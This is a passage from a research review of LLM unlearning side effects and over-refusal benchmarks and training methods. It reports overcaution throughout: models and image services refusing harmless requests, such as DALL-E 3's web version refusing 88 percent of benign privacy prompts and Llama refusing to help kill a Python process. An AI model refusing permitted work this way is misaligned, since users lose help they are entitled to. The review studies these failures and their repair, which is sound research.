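*PreUnlearn* chose its test passages in advance, whereas Ko and colleagues searched for valid questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set doesn't contain the answer. They call these knowledge holes. They tested four methods, three of which they used to remove 50 harmful examples, on subjects such as drug abuse and weapons, from Mistral-7B. For the fourth, RMU, they used the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

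Their first set is the harmless questions built from key words in the forget set. A language model discarded invalid questions and any answerable from the forget set. This left 161 questions for the three methods on Mistral and 105 for RMU. The unlearned models did not affect which questions were kept.

For the second set, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-2-7B to find failures. Llama-2-7B received a starting question and wrote a new one, which the unlearned model answered. The reward was a judge model's score, from 0 for an invalid question to 10 for a valid question that drew gibberish, plus a bonus for variety. The researchers kept only the questions that scored 10 and removed near-duplicates. For RMU, this left 75 of 1,627 candidates.

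The table shows the share of the unlearned models' answers to both sets that received the lowest score, 1 out of 10. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on ordinary answers and on harmful questions paired with irrelevant replies.

| Method | Questions near the forget set | Questions found by search | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 | 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 | 51.6 |
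| NPO with a retain loss | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 | 57.4 |

The search kept only failures, so the figure of 98.7 percent (74 of 75 questions) is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The original model's average score of 7.7 on the same questions is more informative, because it means the search had found abilities that the original model really had.

The 75.2 percent for gradient ascent is more like a true failure rate, because nobody selected those questions for failure. It applies only to questions built from the vocabulary of drugs, explosives and similar subjects. Most users seldom ask about these subjects, though a pharmacist or a chemistry teacher might ask mostly about them. The original model never received the lowest score on this set. MMLU scores showed almost no sign of the damage. With NPO, the score rose by a tenth of a point, although nearly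 a third of the answers to questions near the forget set were worthless.

The topics on which the search found failures depended on the method. For RMU, the failures were on questions about virology, vaccines and related medicine. When asked how virology relates to other sciences, the model produced a string of disconnected words. For the three methods applied to Mistral, the search also found failures on questions about cooking, folklore and entertainment. After NPO, the model began to explain how to catch a butterfly and then repeated a digit and a letter. After gradient ascent, it answered a question about how to tell whether a mushroom is edible with almost nothing but the word "here", repeated many times.

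The researchers had trained the Mistral models until they gave no harmful answers on the forget set, and one experiment suggests that this strict standard caused much of the damage. After 600 training steps with LLMU, 4 percent of the answers on the forget set (two of 50) were still harmful, and only 0.6 percent of the answers near the forget set received the lowest score. By step 740 there were no harmful answers left, but the share of answers near the forget set with the lowest score had risen to 38.5 percent. This is a single training run, but it fits the mathematical result that requiring more forgetting creates more conflicts with permitted knowledge.

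The results also depend on the details of training. Most of these experiments trained small add-ons to the weights. When the researchers used LLMU to train all of the weights, at a much lower learning rate, the share of worthless answers near the forget set fell to between 21 and 24 percent, depending on which of three models judged the answers. The average score varied widely from one run to the next. The three judges agreed closely, so the finding doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

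### Models that also read images

In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge holes in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They made the models unlearn 6,128 pairs of an image and an unsafe question, and used harmless school science questions as the retain set.

The test questions resemble the forget set in form but not in subject, so a cake recipe counts as a neighbour of a bomb recipe. Harmful answers often come as numbered steps or lists of methods, with phrases such as "fill A with B". GPT-4o extracted these patterns and used them to write 800 harmless requests. In one, a user has already tried two ways to open a stubborn jar and asks for others.

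The table gives the results for LLaVA. MM-Vet is a general test of image understanding. GPT-4o graded the quality of the answers to the harmless requests on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Method | Harmful test questions answered harmfully | MM-Vet | Answer quality, harmless requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 23.8 | 7.17 | 1.3% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 60.3% | 24.2 | 2.85 | 0.8% |
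| Training to say "I don't know" | 5.4% | 23.4 | 3.96 | 32.5% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 25.3 | 1.47 | 2.9% |
| NPO | 0.0% | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.0% |

RMU removed all the harmful answers, but the model's answers to harmless requests were nearly worthless. On general tests, its MM-Vet score rose slightly, its POPE score barely changed, and its VizWiz score fell from 39.6 to 31.7. The model rarely refused, so a researcher who counted only refusals would have found almost nothing wrong. Training the model to say "I don't know" caused over-refusal as well as poor answers. Gradient ascent ruined answers to harmless requests and left most of the harmful answers in place.

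NPO scored zero on all three general tests, the full collapse it was designed to avoid. Its inventors got their good results on TOFU with a retain loss, which the NPO loss given by You and colleagues does not include. This row is therefore a poor guide to how well NPO can work with better settings.

RMU also failed on the smaller Qwen model, whose answer quality fell from 7.19 to 1.19. However, the 800 requests deliberately reuse the phrasing that the models had learned to avoid, which makes this one of the harshest tests of its kind. The researchers also tested only the text side. They suggest that unlearning pictures of weapons might make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment, but they haven't tested this.

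### Harmless questions next to hazardous text

A user may mention a forbidden subject while asking about something else. For example, a student might paste an article on biosecurity into a chat and then ask for help with algebra. Ling and colleagues imitated this situation in their three tests of forget-adjacent accuracy.

The mildest test changes one wrong option in an MMLU question, for example by adding "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong answer to a question about what a keloid is (a firm mass of scar tissue). Another test puts a WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question, which might be about accounting. The third puts a short label, such as "biosecurity risk", before the MMLU question instead.

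The results below are percentages for Zephyr-7B, averaged over ten runs. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU to make the forgetting more durable.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | One option changed | After a hazardous question | After a hazardous label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
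| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 27.0 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 20.8 |
| GradDiff | 27.6 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 27.1 | 41.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |

RMU's averages are almost the same as the single-run figures given earlier. With the extra question, the original model's score fell only from 58.1 to 55.9 percent, so distraction accounts for about 2 points of the 27-point drop.

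The mildest test, which changed one answer option, also looks different when RMU is compared with the original model. The original model's accuracy rose by 3 points, probably because the new option, a virus, is easy to rule out in a question about kinds of scar. RMU's accuracy fell by about 4 points on the same questions. Its loss compared with the original model was 8.5 points, roughly twice the loss measured against its own MMLU score.

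KUDA, which like RMU moves a model's internal representations of the forget set, had a more extreme result. The model still scored 55.3 percent on MMLU, but with one wrong option changed it scored 22.9 percent, slightly worse than guessing. A developer who looked only at the original MMLU score would have thought KUDA nearly as good as RMU.

On a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the ordinary MMLU test showed more of the damage. RMU lowered accuracy from 72.9 to 57.3 percent, and adding a hazardous question beforehand lowered it further, to 44.5 percent. The original model scored 73.0 percent with the hazardous question added. RMU also removed less of the hazardous knowledge from this model, leaving accuracy on the hazardous biology questions at 36.3 percent.

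The paper illustrates the failure with short-answer questions. When asked which pigment makes plants green, the Zephyr model unlearned with RMU correctly answered chlorophyll. When the researchers added a preface saying that the question appeared in a biosecurity risk review and that nobody was asking for operational instructions, the model answered "This is a saaaa". When asked which blood cells carry oxygen, with the same preface, it began a story about people in accidents.

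Ling and colleagues attribute this to words about biosecurity moving the RMU model's activations towards the random target, which stops the later layers from producing the answer they otherwise would. Their own method, RA², moves the activations for hazardous text towards ordinary activations instead, and the model trained with it still answered "chlorophyll".

These two examples don't mean that RMU usually produces gibberish near hazardous text. In a separate test, the models wrote out answers to 500 exam questions, each placed after a hazardous one. None of RMU's answers was empty, extremely short or highly repetitive, though they matched the correct answers less well than the original model's did. This test would miss fluent nonsense such as the story about accidents. Still, the common failure seems to be a wrong answer, which is harder for a user to notice than gibberish such as "saaaa".

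Forgetting also doesn't have to cause this loss. In one of the paper's additional experiments, NPO reduced average accuracy on the hazardous questions to 29.9 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for RMU. The NPO model still scored 45.3 percent on MMLU after a hazardous question, about 16 points more than RMU, but lost about 2 points on the ordinary exam. With different settings, it scored 55.6 percent on MMLU after a hazardous question, but its accuracy on the hazardous questions themselves was still 52.8 percent. Comparing methods is of little use unless the models have forgotten about equally well. Ling and colleagues largely met this condition in their main comparison, and *PreUnlearn* did not attempt to.

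### Small models and artificial questions

All of these experiments used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. This is still common practice. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tested its new method on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B and used average MMLU accuracy to check what the models had kept. Ling and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test larger models. Existing results don't indicate whether a larger model would keep hazardous and harmless biology further apart, which would make unlearning cleaner, or connect them more closely.

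The questions are also artificial. Language models wrote many of them, and few people ask about biological weapons and then about abstract algebra. None of the studies sampled real conversations, so they don't show how often ordinary users would encounter the damage. But they all found damage despite using different models, forget sets and definitions of a neighbour, which is more persuasive than any single percentage.

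### Comparison with image models

In language models, as in image models, removal damages knowledge close to the target more than distant knowledge, and broad tests can miss most of the damage. A method that removes the target only weakly can also appear to preserve other knowledge well, as UCE does on objects and NPO does in *PreUnlearn*.

Mentioning the forbidden subject can spoil the permitted part of a request in both language and image models. In Saha and colleagues' work, an image model drew a wooden bird when the prompt also named a bench, the erased concept. In a language model, a preface about biosecurity spoiled the answer to a question about leaves. Most tests of image erasure use prompts that name a neighbouring concept by itself, so they would miss this failure.

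Damage to other concepts may decrease more slowly with distance from the erased concept in language models than in image models. When Wei and colleagues erased objects from an image model with ESD, recognition fell about three times as much for similar objects as for random ones. In *PreUnlearn*, removing knowledge from a language model by gradient ascent lowered accuracy on other topics nearly as much as on the same topic. The difference could be due to the method rather than the medium, because gradient ascent is much less selective than ESD.

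Predictions of the damage have been more accurate for text than for images. In I-CARE, similarity was a weak guide to which image concepts would be damaged. *PreUnlearn* had an easier task, because it averaged over sets of 50 passages on widely different topics, whereas I-CARE compared dogs with other dogs. *PreUnlearn* also used 80 measurements, while I-CARE used one at a time. With distance alone, *PreUnlearn*'s rank correlations for Llama were between 0.35 and 0.60, and the lower end of that range is not far above the 0.28 in one of I-CARE's better cases.

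## Tests of over-refusal and experiments on its causes

Over-refusal can block access to knowledge a model still has, whereas unlearning damages the knowledge itself. To measure over-refusal, researchers need requests that sound dangerous but aren't, and the results depend heavily on how they obtain those requests.

### Handwritten and generated tests

Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, an early test of over-refusal, in 2023. The full set has 250 handwritten safe questions of ten types and 200 unsafe ones. One safe question is how to kill a Python process (a running program). The unsafe questions keep much of the wording but ask for something harmful, so a model that answers everything fails them. In the first experiments, Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38 percent of the safe questions outright.

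Writing questions by hand limits the size of a test. OR-Bench (2024) has about 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, generated by one language model and checked by several others. It also includes a subset of about 1,300 hard prompts that strong models often refuse, and a separate set of harmful prompts. On this test, models that refused more of the harmful prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too.

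Measured over-refusal varies widely with the test used. When Chen, Hao and colleagues tried Llama-2-7B-Chat on three tests, it answered 80 percent of the safe XSTest questions, 55 percent of the prompts in a generated test called PHTest, and 26 percent of OR-Bench's hard prompts. The hard prompts were chosen because models refuse them, so the last figure doesn't show how often ordinary users are refused.

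### An audit of open models

Al Hasan and Biswas measured both over-refusal and harmful answers in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit published in May 2026. They ran four tests, including XSTest and OR-Bench, on 22 open models (21 according to the paper's text) and collected more than 7.1 million answers. A judge model classified each answer as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The table gives some of the OR-Bench results.

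| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused two fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures. Across all the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a developer can infer essentially nothing about how a model handles harmful prompts from how often it refuses harmless ones.

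That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, the published OR-Bench rates have a correlation of about −0.38, meaning that models which refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer harmful answers. Even with Airavata included, the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, is about −0.32. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero, but both fit a weak trade-off at least as well as they fit no relationship.

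The paper also concludes that refusal behaviour is stable within a family of models, but the Llama results fit this poorly. Over-refusal on OR-Bench was 10.4 percent for Llama-2-7B and 11.1 percent for Llama-3-8B, but 3.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3 percent for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

The over-refusal figures are more reliable than the figures for harmful answers. When a second judge model repeated the sorting, the correlation between the two judges' results was 0.990 for over-refusal and 0.356 for harmful answers. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that gave partial help or came with a warning.

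The audit may have understated over-refusal on XSTest. Its XSTest figures are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that it divided by all 450 questions, safe and unsafe, instead of the 250 safe ones. If so, its over-refusal rate of 9.8 percent for Llama-2-7B corresponds to 17.6 percent of the safe questions. In one of those refusals, the model treated a Python process as a "living being".

Average refusal rates also hide differences between the groups that prompts mention. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6 percent of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3 percent of those about Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those about Latinos. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to respond, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

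The audit covers no commercial models, and its open models are well behind the current leaders. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested some of those leaders on small samples.

### OVERT: harmless requests for pictures

The main evidence on image services comes from OVERT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues with 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories. Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the prompts. For seven categories, it adapted questions from an existing text test, turning one about James Bond's driving licence into a request for a picture of his driving record. For the other two, violence and discrimination, it used templates because the existing questions were too mild or too odd to provoke refusals.

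Gemini then removed prompts it judged harmful. The researchers ran each remaining prompt eight times through another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept only those it refused often enough. Like OR-Bench's hard prompts, OVERT therefore overstates how often typical requests fail.

Cheng and colleagues tested five systems on a random sample of 200 prompts per category, or 100 for the web version of DALL-E 3. The API is the version of DALL-E 3 for software developers. All figures are percentages, and every row except the last shows the refusal rate for harmless prompts.

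| Category | DALL-E 3, web | DALL-E 3, API | Imagen 3 | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (individuals) | 88.0 | 7.5 | 36.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Privacy (organisations) | 91.0 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 47.0 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 28.0 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 10.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Sexual content | 36.5 | 34.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
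| Illegal activities | 74.0 | 42.5 | 48.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 57.0 | 20.0 | 19.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Violence | 34.0 | 15.0 | 32.5 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 51.7 | 18.5 | 29.1 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts | 82.5 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 62.2 | 19.5 |

On individual privacy, the web version of DALL-E 3 has an over-refusal rate of 88 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the other version. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both use the same kinds of filter and that OpenAI set stricter rules for the general public. If so, most of the web version's over-refusal comes from policy, not from the image model.

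The type of filter also affects which mistakes a system makes. FLUX1.1 Pro uses a program that inspects the finished picture. It blocked 86.5 percent of the harmless prompts about violence, which is easy to see in a picture, but only 3 percent of those about copyright, which often isn't.

In one category, illegal activities, two systems refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. The web version of DALL-E 3 refused 74 percent of the harmless prompts and 67 percent of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 percent and 58.4 percent. In one pair of prompts, the refused prompt asked for a video game scene about planning smuggling routes, while the accepted one asked for a realistic scene of the same crime.

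Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce refusals by having Gemini rewrite harmless prompts before the image service received them. For prompts about illegal activities, this cut refusals by the web version of DALL-E 3 from 74 to 3 percent and by FLUX1.1 Pro from 72.5 to 46 percent. But only 44 percent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal in image models, and OR-Bench reports one close to 0.9 for language models. Both figures make it look as if developers can improve safety only by having models refuse more harmless requests.

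The OVERT correlation appears to come from the 20 points in the chart of these results, one for each of the five systems in each of four broad categories. The systems' overall averages, in the last two rows of the table, give a lower rank correlation of 0.7. Some of the difference may arise because a topic with strict filters will have both more correct refusals and more mistaken ones.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. Under the threshold model described earlier, products that distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well will show a perfect correlation if their developers chose different levels of strictness. A product that distinguished them better would beat the others on both measures. The DALL-E 3 API already did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both, refusing fewer harmless prompts and giving more safe responses to harmful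 ones.

A fairer test keeps the model the same and changes only its safety training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* did this with six models, using 500 ordinary harmless requests and a standard set of harmful ones. Qwen3-8B originally refused 11.8 percent of the harmless requests and 73.6 percent of the harmful ones. Training it with a method called R2D raised these figures to 71.8 and 98.5 percent. With the paper's own method, PreSafe, which trains a model to judge a request before it starts reasoning, they were 10.8 and 95.5 percent. PreSafe therefore achieved most of R2D's increase in harmful requests refused without refusing more harmless ones.

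In at least one model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, PreSafe raised refusals of harmless requests from 4.0 to 11.4 percent. If a model can only answer in full or refuse, some trade-off between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones is bound to remain wherever it cannot distinguish the two. Safe completions add a third option, which is to give only the harmless part of an answer.

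### Who decides that a prompt is harmless

An over-refusal rate is the share of prompts labelled harmless that a system refuses, so wrong labels can inflate it. In OVERT, Gemini both wrote and labelled the prompts. People then checked 100 prompts per category and agreed with more than 92 percent of Gemini's "harmless" labels in every category. Up to 8 percent of the prompts could therefore be harmful, and a system that refused only those would seem to have an over-refusal rate of up to 8 percent. The DALL-E 3 API's rates for copyright and individual privacy, 5.5 and 7.5 percent, could in principle consist entirely of labelling errors, but the web version's 88 percent could not.

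Other disagreements are about policy. OVERT treats the educational use of copyrighted material as fair use and therefore harmless. But its vision-language judges classified pictures as harmful for 21.0 percent of these prompts with Imagen 3 and 24.5 percent with FLUX1.1 Pro. A company may refuse such requests deliberately to keep a safety margin, but the benchmark counts those refusals as mistakes.

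Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that no definition of harm suits every culture or company, so they let each user of the benchmark change the instructions Gemini follows to write the prompts. In one example, they allow copyrighted works only if the author has died, which replaces requests about proprietary software with requests about *Hamlet* and Van Gogh. A company could use this to check its filters against its own rules, but companies' scores would be harder to compare because each could be using a different test.

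### When rewording changes the answer

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tests whether a model treats the same request consistently when the wording changes, which a refusal rate does not measure. Its dataset, ParaGuard, has about 10,000 prompts, made by rewording 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal tests in five ways each, for example by softening a keyword or changing the tone.

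Each prompt that a model refused was compared with the five most similar prompts that it had answered. A score measured how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the answered ones, based on its representations of the words, the probabilities it gave those words and its perplexity. The confusion rate is the share of refusals with a score of at least 0.75.

| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion rate |
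|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refused at almost the same rate, but their confusion rates were 40.9 and 0.4 percent, respectively. Anonto and colleagues conclude that a model's refusals can be rare and still erratic.

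However, the confusion rate rises when the model processes two prompts more differently, and half of its weight comes from the difference in perplexity. It is not the share of requests for which rewording changed the answer. A large difference might explain why the model answered one prompt and refused the other, in which case a high score would be a sign of less confusion. The rewordings also needed a similarity of only 0.60 on a scale that goes up to 1, so some may have changed the meaning of the request.

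ParaGuard also raises the labelling problem, because it accepted only prompts with an automatic risk score between 0.30 and 0.70. The programs that checked for harm therefore rated every prompt as somewhat risky. Riskier wording seemed to increase refusals. Among otherwise similar rewordings, Mistral 7B refused 9.8 percent of those with high risk scores and 6.4 percent of those with low ones, but these were only about 18 and 11 refusals.

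### Refusal triggers

Training experiments can test the effect of wording more directly, because the researchers know which words the model learned to refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, propose that a model trained to refuse harmful requests also learns to refuse the harmless parts of those requests. For instance, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains "can you help me" and "create a video". If the model sees this request paired with a refusal during training, both phrases may become cues for refusing, which the paper calls refusal triggers.

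To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request while changing as little else as possible. A request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it, so their test of harmlessness relied on a single commercial model. GPT-4o then reworded the triggers to be less and less like the originals.

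They trained two models to refuse the harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B without safety training, and Llama 2 7B. The training gave refusals a weight of 0.2 and answers to ordinary harmless requests a weight of 0.8. The table shows the percentage of harmless test requests that each model refused.

| Test requests | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
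| Original triggers | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Same content, new words | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Several details dropped | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Rewording a trigger without changing its content made almost no difference to refusals, but dropping details reduced them considerably. The models therefore seem to have learned to refuse a kind of situation more than particular words. When the researchers trained Llama 3 only on harmful requests, it came close to the degenerate solution of refusing everything, rejecting every trigger and 96 percent of the least similar versions.

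Triggers don't explain all of the over-refusal. In the main comparison, the Llama 3 model trained with ordinary harmless data refused 96 percent of school maths problems and 99 percent of database tasks. Database commands include alarming words such as "drop" and "execute", but school maths has little in common with the harmful training requests.

### Harmless data matched to the triggers

If triggers cause over-refusal, training the model to answer them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples with 248 built from the triggers. The table gives percentages for the same Llama 3 model in two separate experiments, one that trained it on example answers and one that used reinforcement learning.

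| Requests | Before training | Ordinary harmless data | Matched harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harmless requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School maths problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| OR-Bench hard prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| OR-Bench hard prompts refused, reinforcement learning | 16.8 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| Harmful requests not refused, reinforcement learning | 85.7 | 8.2 | 25.3 |

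The matched data nearly eliminated refusals of maths problems and cut the other mistaken refusals by about 40 to 60 percent. It also raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, from 1.4 to 8.0 percent with example answers and from 8.2 to 25.3 percent with reinforcement learning. Even with matched data, the model refused more than half of OR-Bench's hard prompts, far more than before safety training.

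The harmless data needs to match the triggers closely. When Xue and colleagues built it from versions of the triggers with one or more details dropped, refusals of general harmless requests rose from 21.1 percent to between 54.6 and 60.3 percent, while the share of harmful requests that got through fell to about 4 percent. They detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so all of these figures are approximate.

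### Contrastive refinement

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace over-refusal to a stage before safety training. They estimated how strongly training on one prompt changes a model's response to another, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless but alarming ones and 25 ordinary ones. The link between the harmful prompts and the harmless but alarming ones was strong from the start, and safety training did little to weaken it. Teaching the model to refuse harmful prompts therefore also taught it to refuse harmless but alarming ones.

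Their repair, contrastive refinement, is an extra stage before safety training. It adjusts a middle layer to move the model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of harmless prompts that sound alarming, and keeps the later layers frozen. The harmless prompts are XSTest's 250 safe questions. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on ordinary safety data with the same questions and helpful answers added.

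| Model | Training | OR-Bench hard prompts answered | Harmful requests handled safely | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Safety training only | 72% | 72% | 59% |
| | XSTest questions added | 69% | 77% | 59% |
| | Contrastive refinement first | 83% | 81% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety training only | 34% | 95% | 71% |
| | XSTest questions added | 53% | 95% | 72% |
| | Contrastive refinement first | 71% | 94% | 70% |
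| Llama-3-8B | Safety training only | 59% | 93% | 61% |
| | XSTest questions added | 59% | 91% | 60% |
| | Contrastive refinement first | 85% | 91% | 59% |

Adding the questions to the training data improved only one of the three models on OR-Bench, while using them to separate the representations improved all three. Much of the gain must therefore come from the method, not just the extra data. Safety hardly fell, and it rose in the smallest model.

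The repair for over-refusal did some damage elsewhere. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 45 to 39 percent. A judge model chose the answers of the two larger repaired models over those of the versions with safety training alone in only about 46 percent of comparisons. Lu and colleagues attribute the damage to their method having no explicit way to preserve knowledge.

The benefit was smaller in an independent test. Chen, Hao and colleagues applied contrastive refinement to Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on similar data. Contrastive refinement raised the share of OR-Bench hard prompts answered by 3 to 7 percentage points. On XSTest, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on two of the three models. Gemma answered 72 percent of the safe questions instead of 81 percent.

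### Removing the shared gradient

Chen, Hao and colleagues (October 2026) put more weight on the imbalance between gradients described earlier. They add that refusals are repetitive, so the gradients from harmful examples point in much the same few directions and their effects add up, while gradients from other examples vary more.

Their method, GOAL, first finds the ten main directions in the gradients of harmful examples. When it trains the model on an alarming but harmless prompt, it removes the part of the gradient that lies in those directions. It also pushes the representations of harmful prompts away from those of alarming but harmless ones, as contrastive refinement does, but during safety training instead of before it. The training set had only 500 examples: 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 alarming but harmless ones.

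Llama-2-7B-Chat initially answered 26 percent of OR-Bench hard prompts, compared with 66 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the 500 examples and 77 percent with GOAL. The data therefore accounted for almost four fifths of GOAL's gain. The 13-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern. But on Gemma-7B, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share answered from 62 to 58 percent, while GOAL raised it to 70 percent.

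Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on a collection of four safety tests fell only slightly, from 99.8 percent to 97.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 98.6 percent after GOAL, and its MMLU score didn't change. Some of the training prompts came from OR-Bench's hard set, but GOAL also did well on OKTest, which supplied none. The model answered 97 percent of OKTest's harmless prompts after GOAL, compared with 92 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

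Both parts of GOAL contributed. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 72 percent of the hard prompts with only the gradient correction and 69 percent with only the separation of representations. These results are stronger evidence that the method works than that its explanation of over-refusal is correct. According to that explanation, the gradients of harmful examples cause over-refusal, but GOAL leaves those gradients unchanged and corrects the gradients of harmless examples.

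### Refusal in particular layers

GOAL retrained only layers 12 to 22 of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 32 layers, and retraining all 32 gave the same result on OR-Bench's hard prompts. The model answered fewer of these prompts when only the early layers were retrained (62 percent) or only the late layers (56 percent). The middle layers therefore seem to matter most for correcting over-refusal in this model.

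Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, located refusal differently, by copying weights from a safety-trained model into the model it was trained from. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and an MLP part, which then processes each word's representation separately. The main experiment used RealSafe-R1-7B and its original, a 28-layer version of DeepSeek-R1 without the added safety training.

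The researchers selected 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered. Copying the safety-trained model's MLP weights into every layer of the original reproduced 61 of the correct refusals and 33 of the mistaken ones. Copying the attention weights reproduced only 8 and 2. The 33 is a share of the mistaken refusals, not an ordinary over-refusal rate, because the researchers chose only harmless prompts that the safety-trained model had refused.

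They then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that restored the most correct refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of harmful prompts. In RealSafe-R1-7B, this block alone restored 13 of the 100 correct refusals and 1 of the 100 mistaken ones. Correct and mistaken refusals may therefore be partly separable, although one block restores only a small share of the safety behaviour.

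Copying more of the safety-trained weights didn't always make the model safer. On a smaller set of paired prompts, copying six of the seven blocks produced 24 correct refusals out of 30 and 9 mistaken refusals, while copying all seven produced 19 and 11. The search had chosen the six blocks using the same 30 harmful prompts, so luck may account for some of the advantage. On the larger set, the six blocks restored 64 correct refusals and all seven restored 61, a much smaller difference.

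Layers 8 to 11 barely overlap with the layers that GOAL retrained, but the two studies used different models and had different aims. Zong and colleagues looked for weights that are enough to produce refusals, while Chen, Hao and colleagues looked for weights worth retraining to prevent mistaken ones. Refusals could arise in some layers and still be easier to correct by retraining others.

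## What deployed products show

Companies rarely publish experiments on their deployed products, so most of the evidence comes from announcements, press reports and users' complaints. It still shows what developers do when they have a broad block ready but not a precise one.

### Google's pause on pictures of people

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Users who asked for German soldiers of the 1940s had received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. *Gemini image generation got it wrong* (2024), by Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan, describes two faults in the model. Google had tuned it to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

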